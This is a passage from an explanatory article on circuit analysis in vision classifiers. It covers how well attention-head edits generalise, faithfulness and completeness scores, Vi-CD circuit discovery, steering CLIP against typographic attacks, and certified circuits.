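| Persian cats with beagles | Rarely switch | Often switch | Often switch |
| Teapots with coffee mugs | Rarely switch | Rarely switch | Often switch |

For each group, the main result is the share of images that switched to the intended class, reported alongside the share that switched to any class. Testing more images makes these estimates more precise. If 6 of 10 images switch, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, whereas if 62 of 100 switch, it runs from about 52% to 71%. The researcher should also report the change in logit difference for every image, including those that did not switch.

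### Components that keep a role across images

Gandelsman and colleagues' study of CLIP gives some reason to expect that a head can play the same role across many images. They collected the direct contributions of late attention heads over many ImageNet photographs, then searched a long list of phrases for the ones that best explained the variation in each head's contribution. For some heads, these phrases described one kind of property, such as colour, shape, number or place. Not every head had a clear theme, but a label based on many images is better evidence of a head's role than one switched prediction.

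They then used the labels to choose an edit. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of land birds and water birds against both land and water, and the background often misleads CLIP. Replacing the direct contributions of the place-related heads with their averages improved accuracy on the group of pictures where CLIP had done worst. They chose the heads from the phrases, so this was a test on new images. However, the result concerns several heads and a background cue, not one head separating two classes.

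In a later study, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues moved more directly from one image to many. They examined seven ImageNet classes known to have misleading cues, such as "freight car", which vision models associate with graffiti. For each class, they took one photograph containing the cue and traced the features that led to the prediction. On the freight car photograph, the class feature in layer 10 drew on layer 9 features for graffiti, containers and wheels.

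The researchers ablated the misleading feature and tested the network on other images. Their main measure was how well the class score separated pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating the feature raised this measure from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, an existing method that examines all the training images in a class, reached 0.917, so information from one photograph gave about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. This is good evidence that these features keep their role across images of the same class, although the researchers identified the features by inspection and the measure does not count switched predictions.

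Kim and colleagues also found that images of the same class rely on increasingly similar features in later layers, while images of different classes still share few. A late edit like Joseph's may therefore be more likely to work on other tabbies than an edit in layer 2.

### What a circuit has to do beyond a switch

A component can pass the test on new images and still be only a small part of the mechanism. A circuit is a stronger claim, because the listed components and connections have to produce the behaviour with everything else disabled. Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Kim and colleagues measure the first two with the same formula:

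score of S = (m(S) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

Here m(S) is the class score when only the parts in S are working. They measure it as the logit of the target class minus the average logit, but a logit difference works too.

- Faithfulness is the score when only the circuit works. It should be close to 100%.
- Completeness is the score when everything except the circuit works. It should be close to zero, because a high score means that parts outside the circuit can do the job.
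- Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing superfluous, in one of the several grades defined earlier. Some researchers simply report the circuit's share of all the connections.

The classifier with D, E and F shows why faithfulness is not enough. Its "cat minus dog" difference is 1.5 with all three components in place and −1.1 with none.

| Proposed circuit | Score with only the circuit | Score without the circuit |
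|---|---|---|
| D and E | 96% | 73% |
| E and F | 77% | 23% |
| D, E and F | 100% | 0% |

F can replace E, and most of the score remains when D and E are both removed. A search for a small, faithful circuit might still stop at D and E, because they reproduce nearly all of the network's output.

A switching edit resembles the test in the last column, since it disables a few components and the original prediction disappears. It does not test faithfulness. Head 4 alone would almost certainly fail a faithfulness test, because it depends on information from earlier components.

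Kim and colleagues built their circuits from sparse autoencoder features. They chose the most important features in the last layer, then those in the layer before with the largest estimated effect on the features already chosen, and continued back to the first layer. These are their results on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, averaged over a range of circuit sizes:

| Network | Faithfulness | Faithfulness of random features | Loss after removing the circuit | Loss after removing random features |
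|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 94.1% | 30.2% | 99.6% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 27.5% | 99.8% | 90.1% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 27.0% | 99.7% | 84.4% |

The faithfulness scores are far above those of random features. The losses after removal are less impressive, because removing random features also eliminated most of the score.

The researchers also cap scores at 100%, which can hide an omission. In the original toy classifier, A alone gives a "cat minus dog" difference of 2.0, or 133% of the full value. Capping the score makes A look perfectly faithful, even though A leaves out C, the evidence for "dog".

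### Finding the connections behind a class

A list of important components does not show how information travels between them. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) presents Vi-CD, a method that looks for connections in vision transformers. It adapts a procedure for language models and has four steps.

Vi-CD first represents the network as a graph. Each attention head and MLP layer is a node, and a connection runs from each node to any later node that reads its output from the residual stream. To keep the graph manageable, all the heads in a layer share one input node, but each has its own output. This gives a Base-size transformer 2,041 connections, rather than the 11,611 it would have with a separate input for every head. The graph has no separate nodes for image positions, so Vi-CD cannot single out the CLS token as Joseph did.

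For each class, the researchers took 128 photographs that the network classified correctly. They paired each one with a copy in which software had removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background. Because the rest of the picture stays the same, connections that carry only background information have nearly equal values for both images. This keeps the circuit focused on the object, but it also means that Vi-CD would tend to miss a network's reliance on background cues such as graffiti or water.

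The third step lets the researchers test any set of connections. The input to node v becomes

input to v = sum over earlier nodes u of (k × output of u on the original + (1 − k) × output of u on the copy)

where k is 1 for a connection in the circuit and 0 for any other. Connections in the circuit therefore carry evidence about the object, and the others carry values from the same scene without it.

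Finally, the algorithm goes through the connections one at a time, switching each to its value from the copy. If this lowers the logit difference for the target class by less than a threshold, the algorithm permanently removes the connection from the circuit. The researchers chose thresholds that kept at least about 80% of the original performance. For the ordinary vision transformer, the threshold was 0.0205 for "tabby cat" and ranged from 0.0164 to 0.0715 over the 20 classes listed. The rule limits the loss at each step but not the total. Removing 1,800 connections at a loss of 0.02 each would lower the logit difference by 36, so it is essential to check the finished circuit separately.

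That check measures classification accuracy when only the circuit's connections carry information about the object. The ordinary vision transformer kept near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of its connections, or about 200 by the count above. The best competing method, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance, needed roughly ten times as many for similar accuracy. The main text describes tests on every ImageNet class, but the appendix describes a ten-class subset, so it is unclear how widely these figures apply.

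The accuracy figures also cover only images of the target class, so a circuit that labelled every image "tabby cat" would score 100% on photographs of tabbies. Żukowska and colleagues provide better evidence by merging the circuits for two classes. In CLIP, the merged circuits could classify images from both classes without further training.

They also searched directly for circuits that distinguish two classes, and most of the connections they found were already in the circuits for both classes. Components that separate a cat from a dog may therefore also help recognise each animal, which does not fit well with the idea of a specialised "decider". The 20 classes include "tabby cat" and several dogs, but not "Border collie".

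### Steering as a test of the circuit

If a circuit carries the information that causes a mistake, weakening that information should correct the mistake. Żukowska and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture makes CLIP name the word instead of the object. They found circuits for 13 such words by comparing pictures with and without the text.

For each component that sends information through the circuit, they calculated a direction v, the average difference between its outputs with and without the text. Steering then subtracts part of that direction at each image position:

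new output = old output − α × c × v

The number c measures how much of v the output contains, with negative values set to zero, and α sets the strength.

| Type of text | Attacks that succeed | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
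| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose the α that reduced successful attacks by 90%, so the drop in attacks shown in the table partly reflects that choice. The small loss of accuracy on clean images is more informative. Steering an equal number of connections outside the circuit reduced attacks only after the network's general performance had begun to fall badly.

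Another test used circuits for three types of gun in a different task, matching ordinary photographs with captions. Some captions contained inserted words about danger, and CLIP wrongly chose these for 11.68% of the photographs. Steering the gun circuits lowered this to between 4.86% and 5.69%. But steering random connections lowered it to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

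Steering also changes the whole output of a sending component, which can reach later components through connections outside the circuit. It is therefore better evidence that the circuit contains the right components than that it contains the right connections.

### One circuit per concept

Vi-CD searches for one circuit per class, but a photograph contains many things that could influence a prediction. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) splits the response to a single image into several smaller circuits. One photograph of a scoreboard yielded 17, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock.

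Each circuit starts from a neuron (a filter, in a convolutional network) that responds to the picture more strongly than to about 99% of other images. The researchers set this neuron to zero and see which neurons in the next layer lose the most activation. They keep a connection only if the two neurons also tend to respond to the same images, then repeat this from each new neuron until no more connections qualify. Requiring neurons to respond to the same images makes a circuit easier to interpret, but it may exclude components that help compute a concept without meeting that requirement.

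The main test used 100 ImageNet photographs. In ResNet-50, setting the neurons in the circuits to zero lowered the average logit from 17.17 to 6.41. Zeroing the same number of neurons outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12, and zeroing random neurons lowered it to 15.66. Across four convolutional networks, the average drop was 8.6 for the circuits and 2.35 for random neurons.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are faithful and complete, but the test shows only that the network depends heavily on the selected neurons. To test faithfulness, they would have to disable everything else and run the circuits alone.

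They also used the method to examine a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 had labelled "soccer ball". Zeroing a circuit associated with soccer balls raised the "schipperke" logit, as did doubling the activations of a circuit associated with the dog. This helps explain one mistake but, as with Joseph's demonstration, only tests on more images could show that either circuit plays the same part elsewhere.

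### Different circuits for the same behaviour

If a researcher repeats the search on new photographs of tabbies and finds a different circuit, the network may use several mechanisms, or the search may have found different parts that do the same job.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words. The rule was always the same, but some sequences used common words and others used rare ones. The circuits differed between groups of words, which could suggest separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

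Further tests suggested a single mechanism. Connections found with only one group of words improved accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on the original group. In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy of the full circuits. Even repeated searches with the same group of words found different connections. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit worked about equally well on new word sequences drawn for another search.

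The shared core's apparent accuracy also depended on which connections were kept during evaluation. Some researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

To check that the tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six models where ablation had already shown that the rules relied on different components, the tests found differences in both the circuits and their function.

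That study did not include image classifiers, but Żukowska and colleagues found similar variation in the ones they tested. They searched for each class circuit 20 times, using a different sample of 128 photographs each time. The overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all the connections in either, was typically 0.6 to 0.8. At that overlap, two circuits of 200 connections each share about 150 to 178. Connections from attention heads were the least stable, and larger samples gave more consistent circuits.

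Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the network. That is plausible, but overlap alone cannot establish it. A stronger test would run each tabby circuit on the photographs used to find the others, as the language-model study did with word sequences. If the circuits all worked equally well, their differences would be weak evidence of how the network recognises tabbies. Similarly, if editing only head 4 switches the prediction for one photograph and editing only head 7 switches it for another, that does not by itself show that the network treats the two cats differently.

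### Proving that a circuit holds throughout a region

Tests on more photographs still cover a finite number of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit agrees with the whole network for every possible small change to the pixels of certain images. The condition is

difference between circuit(z) and network(z) ≤ δ, for every image z in the region

The region contains every image within a set distance of one of the chosen images, and δ is the largest difference the researchers accept between the circuit's logits and the network's. If the network's top logit leads by a large enough margin relative to δ, the circuit must predict the same class.

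To prove this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The parts of the copy outside the circuit are fixed, here at zero. A verifier program then calculates limits on how far the two outputs can differ anywhere in the region. The one-at-a-time search described earlier can use this proof as its test.

They compared this method with an ordinary search that checks only sampled images. For each dataset, they ran both on 100 batches of images:

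| Images | Size, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that hold throughout the region | Size, certified search | Time, certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Tiny photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
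| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits held, and they were only slightly larger than those found by ordinary searches. The ordinary searches took less than half a second on average, so the main drawback of the proof is the extra time it takes.

A second certificate keeps the input image fixed and varies the replacement values, letting the activations outside the circuit take any values that images in a region could produce. Only 33% to 63% of circuits found using zeros or averages as replacement values met this condition, depending on the dataset. For the certified circuits, small changes in the replacement values could not break the match with the network.

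Neither certificate replaces a test on held-out images. The region covers slight changes to known pictures, and a photograph of a different tabby would normally lie far outside it. The method is also hard to scale. The networks come from the verification literature, including its annual competition, and none of the four datasets approaches ImageNet in size or variety. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are limited for state-of-the-art models, so a certificate for a circuit around Joseph's head probably won't be possible soon.
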